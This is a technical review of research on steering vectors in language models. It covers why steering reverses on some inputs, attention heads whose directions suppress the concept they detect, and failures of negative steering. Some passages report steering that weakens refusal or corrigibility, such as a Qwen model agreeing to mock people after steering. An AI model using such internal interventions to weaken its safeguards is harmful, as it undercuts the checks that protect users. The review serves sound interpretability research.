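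Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives more detail on these experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29 to 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, but the effect reversed on 9.5 to 22.5% of inputs. On the six least steerable, it reversed on about half of the inputs, and for some prompt types even the average effect was negative.

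Pairs of vectors trained for the same behaviour with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They tended to succeed on the same datasets, but their effects on individual inputs matched much less closely, and the effects of vectors from the five-example prompt were negatively correlated with those of many others. So the inputs on which steering reverses depend partly on how the experimenter built the vector.

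Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a dataset steers. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. They measure this with the discriminability index, the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each class:

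d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

The more the differences vary in direction, the more they cancel when averaged, and the shorter the steering vector is relative to them. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean that their average cosine with the steering vector was about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least. Even a good steering vector therefore only roughly matches the differences for most of the questions used to compute it.

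Braun also checked separation along directions from two trained classifiers. These separated the classes even on datasets where the difference of means left them overlapping. This is weak evidence that the behaviour has a clear linear representation which the difference of means misses, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he used to train the classifiers. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

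### A two-dimensional example

A made-up example shows how averaging can give a vector that is wrong for some inputs. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation records the answer letter and the second records the behaviour. For a given question, let d be the activation for the positive answer minus the activation for the negative answer. Assume that the later layers favour the positive answer to the extent that steering moves the activation along d. The effect of adding a steering vector v is then v·d.

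| Size of the letter part | d when A is positive | d when B is positive | Average, v | Effect when A is positive | Effect when B is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Unequal | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | +5 | −1 |

Each kind of question makes up half of the dataset. If the letter parts of the differences are equal in size, they cancel in the average and the vector works on every question, although its cosine with each difference is only 0.32. If they are unequal, some of the letter part remains in the average even though the dataset is balanced. Adding the resulting vector, v = (1, 1), then moves questions with answer B the wrong way, because its dot product with their difference, (−2, 1), is (1 × −2) + (1 × 1) = −1.

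The average effect is positive in both rows, and under this assumption it can never be negative, because the average of v·d over the training questions equals the dot product of v with the average of d, which is v·v = ‖v‖². A difference-of-means vector will therefore look at least slightly successful on average, however much the differences vary in direction. When they vary widely, ‖v‖² is small, and more of the individual effects can be negative.

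Coordinates other than the answer letter can also conflict. A dataset about myopia might mix questions about money with questions about health, and the model might represent impatience differently in each. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model represents each as several separate behaviours. Braun similarly describes the answer-letter bias as one case of a wider problem, in which differences point in divergent directions. The first row of the table shows that this divergence doesn't cause reversals when the divergent parts cancel completely.

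### Prediction without a proven cause

In the thesis, Braun says that the link between geometry and reliability is correlational. He suggests that agreement, separation and successful steering may all result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. To prove this, researchers would have to shape a model's representations during training and observe how steering changed, which he considers infeasible at present.

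Braun's prompt experiments come fairly close to intervening on one of the predictors, the agreement among activation differences. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough to give almost the same vector as the full training set. But the vectors did not become meaningfully more reliable. Perhaps the differences agreed because every pair contained the same contrast between two instructions, and not because the model represented the behaviour more consistently. Braun tested all the vectors on the plain prompt format, which may have put the vectors from the modified prompts at a disadvantage. Even so, the result suggests that raising agreement is not enough to prevent reversals.

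A correlation can still help choose where to steer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes how closely 500 differences agree at each layer to find where a concept is likely to have a useful direction. The best region depended strongly on the concept, whereas Tan and colleagues had found nearly the same best layer for most of their datasets.

### From answer letters to free text

All of these reversals were measured as changes in the logits of answer tokens. Tan and colleagues justified this measure by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice and free-text results generally agreed, but the corrigibility example from Pres and colleagues shows that the two formats can give different results.

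Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. Topic, sentiment and readability moved as intended on average. In the smallest Llama model, for example, the mean sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed as follows:

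| α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Toxicity was harder to produce. In Llama 8B, it stayed low until α reached about 2, where text quality collapsed. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. For all four properties, strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the summaries, which first included invented facts that fit the target property and then repeated words associated with it. Larger models' summaries degraded less.

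This is good evidence that contrastive vectors can work outside multiple choice and on newer models than Llama 2. It is much weaker evidence that they work reliably, because the average can rise even if steering has the opposite effect on some articles. At α = 1, the mean sentiment in the table rises by 0.28, while the reported spread around each of the two means is 0.5. Detecting reversals would require comparing each article's steered and unsteered summaries.

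### Letting the vector depend on the context

If one average direction can't suit every input, the steering vector could change with the activation. In the second row of the made-up example, it would be (4, 1) for some questions and (−2, 1) for others, and the method would have to select between them using only the activation. *IDEEA* (2026) does something similar by grouping training activations into clusters, each with its own direction. One version steers each new input along the direction of the nearest cluster.

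Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, first tried a simple version of the idea. They stored activations from answers that showed the behaviour, found the 64 nearest to the current activation, and steered towards their average. With activations moved the same distance under both methods, this raised accuracy (the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer) more than an ordinary contrastive vector did on two datasets, corrigibility and coordination with other AIs. Neither method worked on narcissism. They had chosen the first two datasets because steering has a strong effect on them and their slopes form a single cluster. The comparison therefore shows a gain where steering already worked, but doesn't include datasets with a separate cluster of reversed inputs.

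Their full method trains a small neural network f to score how strongly an activation shows the concept. The steering direction is the gradient of that score,

v(h) = ∇f(h)

which is the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current activation. If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would reduce to steering along the weights of a probe. The nonlinear network allows the direction to vary. The method also steers several layers at once, using one scoring network for all of them, and recalculates the direction as the text grows.

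Li and colleagues compared it with other methods on seven multiple-choice datasets, and with Llama also on free text:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Qwen 3 14B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, free-text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 59.8% | 2.20 |
| Contrastive vector, one layer | 61.9% | 66.3% | 2.23 |
| Contrastive vectors, several layers | 64.3% | 66.8% | 2.30 |
| Best competing method | 74.2% | 69.6% | 2.82 |
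| Steering vector field | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.86 |

On narcissism, where the nearest-neighbour version had failed, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.2% to 90.2%. The final accuracy of 87.2% means that steering can have pushed the model into a wrong answer on at most 12.8% of inputs, although it may have weakened the right answer on others without changing the choice.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the context. Using ordinary vectors at several layers did little better than using them at one, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain the gain. But the full method also coordinates those layers and trains its directions on a classification task, and either could help even with a fixed direction. In free text, where the advantage almost disappears, BiPO came closest. It learns a single fixed vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so a fixed vector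 can do nearly as well there if it comes from training instead of averaging.

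## Attention-head directions that detect a concept and suppress it when added

Torop and colleagues found inverted-steering vectors, which detect a concept but on average suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. Anti-steerable inputs, by contrast, are exceptions to a vector that works on average. Each inverted-steering vector belongs to a single attention head. This matters in practice because a widely used steering method chooses heads by how well they detect the concept, so it may choose these heads.

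### Choosing heads by how well they detect

At each token position, an attention head produces a short vector a. To compute it, the head maps the residual stream at this and earlier positions into a smaller space and takes a weighted mix of the results. The head's output matrix O then maps a back to full length, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream:

h ← h + O₁a₁ + O₂a₂ + …

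Steering a head means replacing a with a + αu, where u is usually the difference-of-means vector of that head's outputs. Since O is linear, this adds the fixed vector αOu to the residual stream (ignoring normalisation). Steering a head is therefore ordinary steering, restricted to the directions the head can write to the residual stream.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that made head steering popular. To make LLaMA 7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, Li, Patel and colleagues trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. The method steers the K heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's activations along its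 own direction by α times their standard deviation along that direction. The multiplier α is positive and the same for every head.

The main score on TruthfulQA is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer. This score rose from 30.5% without steering to 42.3% with difference-of-means vectors, compared with 34.8% for probe weights and 31.2% for random directions. Steering every head instead of the best ones gave 35.4%. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

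These comparisons are good evidence for steering a few heads along the difference of means. But they measure only the joint effect, so they don't show whether each chosen head pushes the output the right way. Suppose 48 heads have effects of equal size that add up, and 12 of them push the wrong way. The total is then 36 − 12 = 24 units instead of 48, so the experimenter still sees steering work, but with half the possible effect.

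Later work kept the assumption that heads that detect a concept well are good places to steer. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes with small neural networks to make the probes more accurate and so choose better heads. *IDEEA* (September 2026) still steers the heads with the highest probe accuracy, on the grounds that this maximises the effect. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues relied on a similar idea in *DISCO* (2025), which steers the query and value vectors inside attention heads, partly because a larger share of those spaces separates concepts well.

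### Three conditions for an inverted vector

Torop and colleagues define an inverted-steering vector by three conditions, each with a threshold the experimenter sets. The second and third conditions apply only over a range of steering strengths that don't degrade the model's output.

The first condition is a high AUC for u on the head's own outputs. The second is a large effect in the reversed direction. If m(α) is the average concept score of the model's answers at strength α, the size of the reversed effect is

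(highest m(α) for α ≤ 0) − (lowest m(α) for α ≥ 0)

The third condition is that m(α) falls nearly steadily as α increases, as measured by the Spearman rank correlation between the two, which is −1 if every increase in α lowers the score. A regular-steering vector also has a high AUC, but it has a large effect in the intended direction and a correlation near +1.

The third condition is necessary because a vector can meet the second without being inverted. If adding and subtracting a vector both raise the score by 0.3, the reversed and regular effects are both 0.3. The rank correlation is then about zero, which rules the vector out. But the conditions don't require adding and subtracting to have equally large effects. A vector that raises the score by 0.5 when subtracted and barely lowers it when added could meet all three, so an inverted vector may also show sign asymmetry.

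### The search for inverted vectors

Torop and colleagues searched Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for these directions, using five concepts: corrigibility (here, agreeing to become less helpful, harmless or honest), wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. For each pair of model and concept, they built a difference-of-means vector for every head from questions with two lettered answers. They kept heads with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) and steered each one separately at more than 40 strengths between −200 and 200.

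They scored each run from the answer logits. They discarded a strength if it produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model, or if more than 80% of the answers chose the same option. For each pair, they then dropped every vector with a rank correlation above −0.5 and kept the three with the largest reversed effect. They selected three regular vectors in the corresponding way. This gave 45 vectors of each kind, which they measured again on separate test questions. The separate questions are important because choosing the most extreme results from many heads would exaggerate the effects if the same questions were used for both selection and measurement.

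One of the clearest cases is a head in Qwen that detects wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97. Its reversed effect was 0.5, and the rank correlation between α and the wealth-seeking score was −1, so the score fell with every increase in α. This can't happen in the solvable model, where the probability of the target concept always rises with α.

Inverted vectors also changed free-text answers. One question asked whether the model would try to become wealthy on a planet where knowledge makes that easy. Gemma normally replied that it absolutely would. With an inverted wealth-seeking vector added at α = 30, it answered that as an AI it had no personal desires and that gaining wealth wouldn't fit its function. Subtracting an inverted corrigibility vector in Qwen (α = −30) had the opposite kind of effect, and the model agreed to poke fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions, which it had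 politely declined to do without steering.

### Reading the sign from later heads

Finding the sign of each head by generating text is expensive, because someone has to produce and judge answers at several strengths for every head. Torop and colleagues propose a cheaper test that looks at how later heads react:

1. Choose the head to be tested, and list all heads in later layers that detect the concept well.
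2. Run the model on questions about the concept, without answers. At the last token before the model would reply, record each later head's concept score, a′·u′, where a′ is its output and u′ its own difference-of-means vector.
3. Add αu to the head being tested, run the same questions, and record how much each later score changes.
4. For each later head, average the change over the questions and divide by the standard deviation of its unsteered scores. This puts all the heads on the same scale.
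5. Repeat for several values of α and fit a line for each later head. Its slope shows whether the head moves towards the concept or away from it as α increases.
6. Average the slopes. If the average is negative, reverse the sign of the steering vector.

The table gives made-up values for three later heads, where r(α) is the result of step 4. Each slope uses Tan and colleagues' steerability formula, which here is Σ α · r(α) / 10.

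| Later head | r(−2) | r(−1) | r(0) | r(1) | r(2) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.23 |
| Second | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

The average slope is about −0.13, so adding the vector mostly lowers the concept score in the later heads, although it necessarily raises the score in the steered head. The test would classify the vector as inverted, even though the score rises slightly in the second head.

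Torop and colleagues call this average the spoof score, because steering makes a head's output look as though the concept were present whether or not it is. They also prove that r(α) can be estimated reliably from a limited number of questions. The proof covers only sampling error, so whether the later heads predict the model's behaviour has to be tested empirically.

On the 90 selected vectors, the spoof score separated regular from inverted ones with an AUC of 0.91. The sign of the score classified 81% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC rose to 0.99 among the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects. This supports the idea that the score tracks a real distinction, but it also suggests that the score would do worse on ordinary heads, since the 90 vectors were already among the most extreme the search could find.

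How much time the test saves depends on the task. For one steering strength on the corrigibility questions, the test and direct scoring of lettered answers each took 2 to 4 seconds, while generating free text took about one and a half to three minutes. With such questions, an experimenter could therefore steer each head and determine its sign from the answers in about the same time as the test takes. The test is more useful when there are no answer options to score, or when the signs might differ between lettered answers and free text.

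### What flipping the signs achieves

Torop and colleagues used the spoof score to repair Inference-Time Intervention. They ranked heads by AUC as usual, but reversed the direction's sign for any chosen head with a negative spoof score. They compared this with the ordinary method in 30 free-text experiments, which covered both promoting and suppressing each concept. They used validation questions to tune each method's strength and number of heads, from 8 to 128, allowing at most 5% of responses to be degraded. A judge model rated truthfulness as 0 or 1 and the other concepts from 1 to 4. Degraded responses received the worst possible score, so broken text couldn't count as success.

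Flipping the signs improved results in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three exceptions were among the 10 experiments on Qwen, and Torop and colleagues don't explain them.

Gemma's truthfulness scores show how badly a single sign can work:

| Gemma 3 12B, truthfulness | Unsteered | Ordinary method | Flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Suppression | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

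The ordinary method failed to promote truthfulness, and its attempt to suppress truthfulness slightly increased it. Subtracting all the vectors would therefore have promoted truthfulness better than adding them did. But even the 0.75 from subtraction falls well short of the 0.82 from choosing a sign for each head. (A fair comparison would tune the subtraction for promotion, which might raise the 0.75 somewhat.)

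The largest gain, 138%, was for corrigibility in Gemma. It must come from promotion, because a score on a scale from 1 to 4 can't fall by more than 75%. The flipped version scored at most 4, so the ordinary method scored at most 4/2.38 ≈ 1.68, below the unsteered model's 1.75. Here, too, the ordinary method seems to have moved the model slightly the wrong way.

In 6 of the 30 experiments, the search for a steering strength settled on 0.25, the smallest available, when using the ordinary method. It never did with flipped signs. A likely reason is that stronger pushes with the wrong signs either worsened the concept score or damaged the text.

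The smallest gains mean little individually. A gain of 0.9% on a score of 2 is about 0.02 points, while the sampling error of an average over Gemma's 152 corrigibility test questions is about 0.07. The 27 successes in 30 comparisons are more convincing. If each comparison were a coin toss, 27 or more successes would occur about four times in a million. The comparisons aren't independent, because promoting and suppressing a concept use the same heads and signs, but dependence alone is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

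Some of the improvement may come from breaking up a set of vectors that all push together, rather than from finding the right sign for each. Flipping the signs of the same number of randomly chosen heads would test this. Torop and colleagues suggest that wrong signs may also explain why Inference-Time Intervention gave uneven results in earlier studies, sometimes doubling a baseline score and sometimes falling below it. The Gemma results make this plausible, but the earlier studies used other models and settings, and nobody has yet repeated them with corrected signs.

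### Why a detector might work against its concept

Torop and colleagues describe the reaction of later heads as a correlate of the different causal roles of regular and inverted vectors, not as the explanation. The later heads may carry the suppression to the output, or they may only respond to a change that reaches the output by another route. One could test this by steering while holding the later heads at their unsteered values. If the suppression disappeared, the later heads would be part of its cause.

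Adding a head's concept direction may suppress the concept because each head contributes only one term to the residual stream. Suppose one coordinate of the stream represents the concept. When the concept is present, four components each add 1 to this coordinate, and a fifth component, an attention head, subtracts 0.5. The total is 3.5, so the stream still represents the concept as present. The fifth head also detects the concept perfectly, because its output differs between texts with the concept and texts without it. But its difference-of-means vector has a value of -0.5 on this coordinate, so adding twice that vector lowers the coordinate by 1, and later heads read less of the concept.

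This explanation would reconcile inverted vectors with the earlier results for difference-of-means vectors. The difference of means v for the whole residual stream is the sum of the differences contributed by all its components. A single head's contribution Ou can have a negative inner product with v, even though v·v is always positive. So v can promote the concept overall while including contributions that suppress it. The explanation is easy to test by checking whether the sign of (Ou)·v predicts which vectors are inverted.

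There is some evidence that such heads exist. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, added a refusal vector to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 15 and estimated how much each later component contributed to the effect. Head 6 in layer 17 strongly counteracted it. They then calculated this head's direct response to the steering vector and looked at which tokens that output favours. The tokens made no sense, but reversing the output's sign produced words about harm, so the head was apparently removing a concept that steering had added.

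Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Representing a concept well in some heads might then force others to represent its opposite. The researchers also found that freezing every head's attention weights, which determine how much the head takes from each earlier token, reduced the success of refusal steering by only 8.83% on average. The heads therefore mostly passed the vector on through their fixed matrices. If that holds for other concepts, a head would work for or against a given concept fairly consistently across prompts, as the averages for inverted vectors suggest.

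Cheng and colleagues steered the residual stream and observed one head's response, whereas Torop and colleagues steered the heads themselves. Nobody has shown that steering the opposing head in Gemma 2 would yield an inverted vector, and one head for one concept is too little evidence to establish a general link. The inversion could also arise after the head, if the head writes the concept with the right sign and later layers overcompensate.

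### How common inverted vectors are

The search was designed to find inverted vectors, so it shows that they exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. They are unlikely to be specific to one model or concept, because each of the 15 pairs yielded three. But a model has hundreds of heads, and three could be a small or a large share of those that detect a given concept. The comparison has equal numbers of regular and inverted vectors because of the selection rule.

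Testing random directions in the same heads would make the finding easier to interpret. Some random vectors would also steadily lower the concept score as the steering strength α rises, because their signs are arbitrary. If they did this about as often as the difference-of-means vectors, a head's ability to detect a concept would not help predict which direction to steer in. If random vectors did this much more often, detection would still be a useful guide, with some exceptions.

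The reliability of an individual flip also depends on the share of vectors that are inverted. Suppose 10 of 100 heads are inverted and the spoof score classifies both kinds correctly 81% of the time. Flipping every head classified as inverted would correctly flip about 8 inverted heads and wrongly flip about 17 regular ones, so most of the flips would be mistakes. Since the flips improved nearly all the experiments, either inverted vectors are more common than that among the best detectors, or the mistakes mainly affect heads whose influence is too weak to matter. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

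### Inverted vectors and reversed inputs

Steering that reverses on single inputs is a different problem from an inverted vector, which has the wrong effect on average. Braun and colleagues found more single-input reversals where the vector separated the two classes poorly, whereas inverted vectors separate them well. Good separation is therefore a sensible requirement for a steering vector, but it doesn't guarantee that adding the vector will promote the concept.

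Flipping a vector's sign improves the average result if the vector is inverted. If the vector instead moves 70% of inputs the right way and 30% the wrong way, flipping it swaps the two groups and makes the overall result worse. Even flipping an inverted vector may not improve the result on every input, because all three conditions concern averages or separation between groups. The vector could still promote the concept on a minority of questions, which would become anti-steerable after the flip.

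Reversing the sign works only if steering has a consistent effect, and some directions that detect a concept well have no such effect. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve a puzzle by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model can return to an earlier step when an attempt fails. By the end of its working, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Yet steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect working gave no more consistent improvement than steering randomly chosen heads, and reversing the sign didn't help.

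Steering had small, mixed effects on accuracy. On 256 test problems, one of the best settings corrected five answers and made three correct answers wrong. Steering all 22 available heads along the probe directions corrected three and made seven wrong. The vectors also changed the length of the working and how often the model backtracked. Nwadike and colleagues optimised vectors directly to make correct answers more likely, but found no reliable gain when the model had to generate its own solution.

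Steering a model toward correct answers may be unusually hard. A model can refuse more often or express more interest in money by choosing different words, but to solve a puzzle it has to find the right sequence of operations, which differs from one problem to the next. A single vector that marks the model's working as promising doesn't contain that sequence, whether it is added or subtracted.

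## Subtraction that fails to reverse the effect, and shifts too small to change the text

Flipping the sign of a steering vector helps only if subtracting the vector does the opposite of adding it. In some experiments, adding and subtracting move the output the same way. In others, a concept is easy to read from the activations, but steering in either direction leaves almost every answer unchanged. In the solvable model, the first failure cannot occur for a whole concept, because negative steering always lowers the concept's total probability. The second can occur at small steering strengths, where a token can gain probability without changing rank.

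### Good news and bad news

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, built steering vectors for good and bad news in three small models: Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The prompts came in sets of three about the same event. One said that the writer had been accepted into a PhD programme, one said rejected, and a neutral one mentioned only an email about the programme. Venkatesh scored the model's next-token probabilities with two short word lists:

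score = average log p(positive words) − average log p(negative words)

The positive words included "congratulations", "thrilled" and "amazing". Before steering, good news raised this score and bad news lowered it on 79 to 95% of prompts, depending on the model.

Venkatesh then used activation patching to choose a layer for each kind of news. These layers were 53 to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news. At each layer, the steering vector was the average difference in activations between emotional and neutral prompts at the last token, rescaled to length 1. Venkatesh added it to 50 unrelated neutral prompts, such as a sentence about borrowing a library book, at strengths from −20 to 20.

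The good-news vector worked well on average. The score rose steadily with α in all three models, though subtraction was less reliable than addition on individual prompts:

| Model | Mean change in score at α = 10 | Prompts that α = 10 made more positive | Prompts that α = −10 made more negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +4.43 | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5B | +3.07 | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen 3B | +1.13 | 92% | 84% |

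Adding the bad-news vector should have lowered the score. In Llama the effect was strongly inverted, and in the Qwen models the score barely changed.

The choice of layer may explain this. Venkatesh picked the layer where patching had the "maximum" effect on the score, but bad news lowers the score. If "maximum" meant the highest signed value rather than the largest change in either direction, this rule would select a layer where patching in bad news lowered the score least. The token position may also be a problem. Venkatesh measured the vector at the last token, but the patching signal tended to be strongest around the phrase that gives the outcome, and in an early layer little of it may have reached the last token.

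Rescaling a steering vector to length 1 can hide such a problem. An average is short when the differences being averaged cancel, as they did on the least steerable datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A short average is therefore a sign that the vector represents the concept poorly, but after rescaling it shifts the model's activations as far as any other rescaled vector.

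Even the successful good-news results don't show that the text changed. A rise of 4.43 means that a typical positive word became about 84 times as likely relative to a typical word on the other list. If "thrilled" went from one in a million to 84 in a million, a reader would almost never see the difference.

### Neurons for heavy and light proteins

In an example from biology, the positive and negative versions of an intervention moved a measurement in the same direction. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence, much as ordinary language models predict words. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe what each neuron in several such models responds to, which made it possible to select neurons by labels such as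 high or low molecular weight.

To generate a protein, they started from a random sequence, hid some of its amino acids, changed the selected neurons' activations while the model ran, and filled the gaps from the resulting probabilities. They repeated this many times. Their rule for changing a neuron's activation z was

z ← a · z + b

With a = 10 and b = 3 in a 35-million-parameter model, steering the "high" neurons made the proteins heavier and steering the "low" neurons made them lighter. Steering randomly selected neurons produced no such trend.

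Banerjee and colleagues expected negative values to reverse these effects, so that "low" neurons would act like "high" ones. With a = −10 and b = −5, the result depended on the property. The effects reversed completely for the GRAVY score, which measures how strongly a protein repels water, but had no clear direction for the instability index. For molecular weight, negative steering made the proteins heavier whether it was applied to the "low" or the "high" neurons.

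This rule differs from subtracting a vector, which may explain the odd result. Multiplying by −10 makes a negative activation positive, so a neuron at z = −1 goes to 10 − 5 = 5. The rule lowers an activation only when z is above about −0.45. If the selected neurons often have values below that, "negative steering" switches them on where they were off. Negative steering of "high" neurons could then add weight for the same reason positive steering does.

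It's also possible that any strong disturbance of this kind favours heavier amino acids. Repeating the negative experiment with random neurons would test this. Subtracting a fixed amount from each activation would test whether the sign change matters.

### A readable direction and unchanged wagers

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give the clearest example of a concept that a model encodes but that hardly changes its behaviour when used for steering. They started from the realization effect, a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less once the loss is settled. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between open and settled outcomes, and whether steering along that difference changes how much it bets.

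The direction was the average layer 18 activation for settled outcomes minus the average for open ones, computed over 756 matched pairs of prompts. It also separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including 40 pairs written by another language model, though less clearly when the prompt included a request for a bet.

They rescaled the direction to length 1 and added it at the final token on 648 prompts. Each prompt asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. At all five strengths tested (−50, 50, 75, 100 and 150), the median change was zero for both answers. The mean wager rose at every strength, by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths and by 12 at −50.

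The means are a poor guide to a typical answer. At α = −50, there were 478 usable pairs of steered and unsteered answers, and six wagers that rose by 940 francs each would be enough to produce the whole average rise. Many responses broke the required format of exactly two numbers, but the pattern was the same among those that followed it.

In a separate test, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper, and compared the probabilities of the two labels. This time the vector shifted the answers in the expected directions. The model's answer was "realized" for 14.0% of the 648 prompts without steering, 19.8% at α = 100 (about 38 more prompts) and 12.0% at α = −100 (about 13 fewer).

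One can separate the part of a result that depends on the sign of α from the part that doesn't. If Δ(α) is the change from the unsteered model, then

odd part = (Δ(α) − Δ(−α)) / 2

even part = (Δ(α) + Δ(−α)) / 2

Changing the sign of α reverses the odd part but not the even part, which depends only on the size of α.

| Measure | Adding | Subtracting | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Realized" labels, α = ±100 | +5.8 points | −2.0 points | 3.9 | 1.9 |
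| Mean wager in francs, α = ±50 | +7.2 | +11.8 | −2.3 | 9.5 |
| Mean risk rating, α = ±50 | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

The odd part is larger for the labels, but the even part is larger for the wagers and risk ratings, so there is no sign that the direction itself controls the wagers or ratings. An even part doesn't prove that the vector acted only as a disturbance, though. In the earlier joy example, the probabilities changed by +41 and −13 points, which gives an even part of 14, even though the logits moved symmetrically. The label result may be similar, because so few prompts already had the label "realized" that subtraction had little to remove.

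The label test has other weaknesses. Walsh and Barkett warn that some prompts contained the classification instruction twice, and they treat the result only as a diagnostic. They also used a slightly different direction, computed from all their pairs instead of only the training pairs. Finally, they corrected for the model's general preference between the labels separately at each strength. Depending on how this correction works, it could have removed part of the steering effect, because a push towards "realized" on every prompt looks like a general preference.

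The wager test could also have missed small effects, because Walsh and Barkett measured the number in the model's text, and a modest change in the logits would usually leave that number the same. The expected direction of the effect is also unclear. When they tested a range of models without steering, settled losses increased wagers, contrary to the human pattern. If being settled raises bets after some outcomes and lowers them after others, averaging over all outcomes could hide both effects.

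Their strongest evidence doesn't depend on steering. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far apart the two activations were along the direction and how far apart the two wagers were. The correlation between these distances was only 0.07, and for risk ratings it was 0.001. The variation in Gemma's bets therefore seems to have little to do with this direction, at least on these prompts.

### Rank changes that reach the text

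A small part of a concept's representation can produce most of its effect on what a model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) shows this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call these directions Jacobian lens vectors because they compute them from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

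In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they measured how much of the activation lay along the lens vectors for its choice and for another item, and exchanged the two amounts. When they replaced soccer with rugby in this way, the model answered "Rugby". They only swapped in items that had ranked eleventh or lower among the possible next tokens, and 88% of these reached the top five. Reaching the top five doesn't necessarily change the answer, but examples like rugby show that the swap can change the text.

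The researchers repeated the test with ordinary concept vectors, each built from the model's average activation when asked about the concept. They split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, and rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. Although the lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, swapping it brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

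This suggests how a concept could be easy to detect but hard to steer. A detector can use any part of the activation that varies with the concept, including the large part that hardly affects the answer. If a steering vector consists mostly of that part, most of the push has little effect on the answer. It is unknown whether this applies to the realization direction in Gemma, but splitting that direction in the same way could test it.

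The effect also depends on the task. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered Gabriel García Márquez. After the lens vectors for Spanish and French were swapped, it answered Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who looked only at the continuation would have concluded that the swap did nothing.

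In a test with 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 changed the most likely answer to the one that fitted the new concept, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present, partly because a swap exchanges the amounts along the two lens vectors. If those amounts are 5 and 0, the swap writes 5 units of the new concept, but if they are 0.5 and 0, it writes only half a unit.

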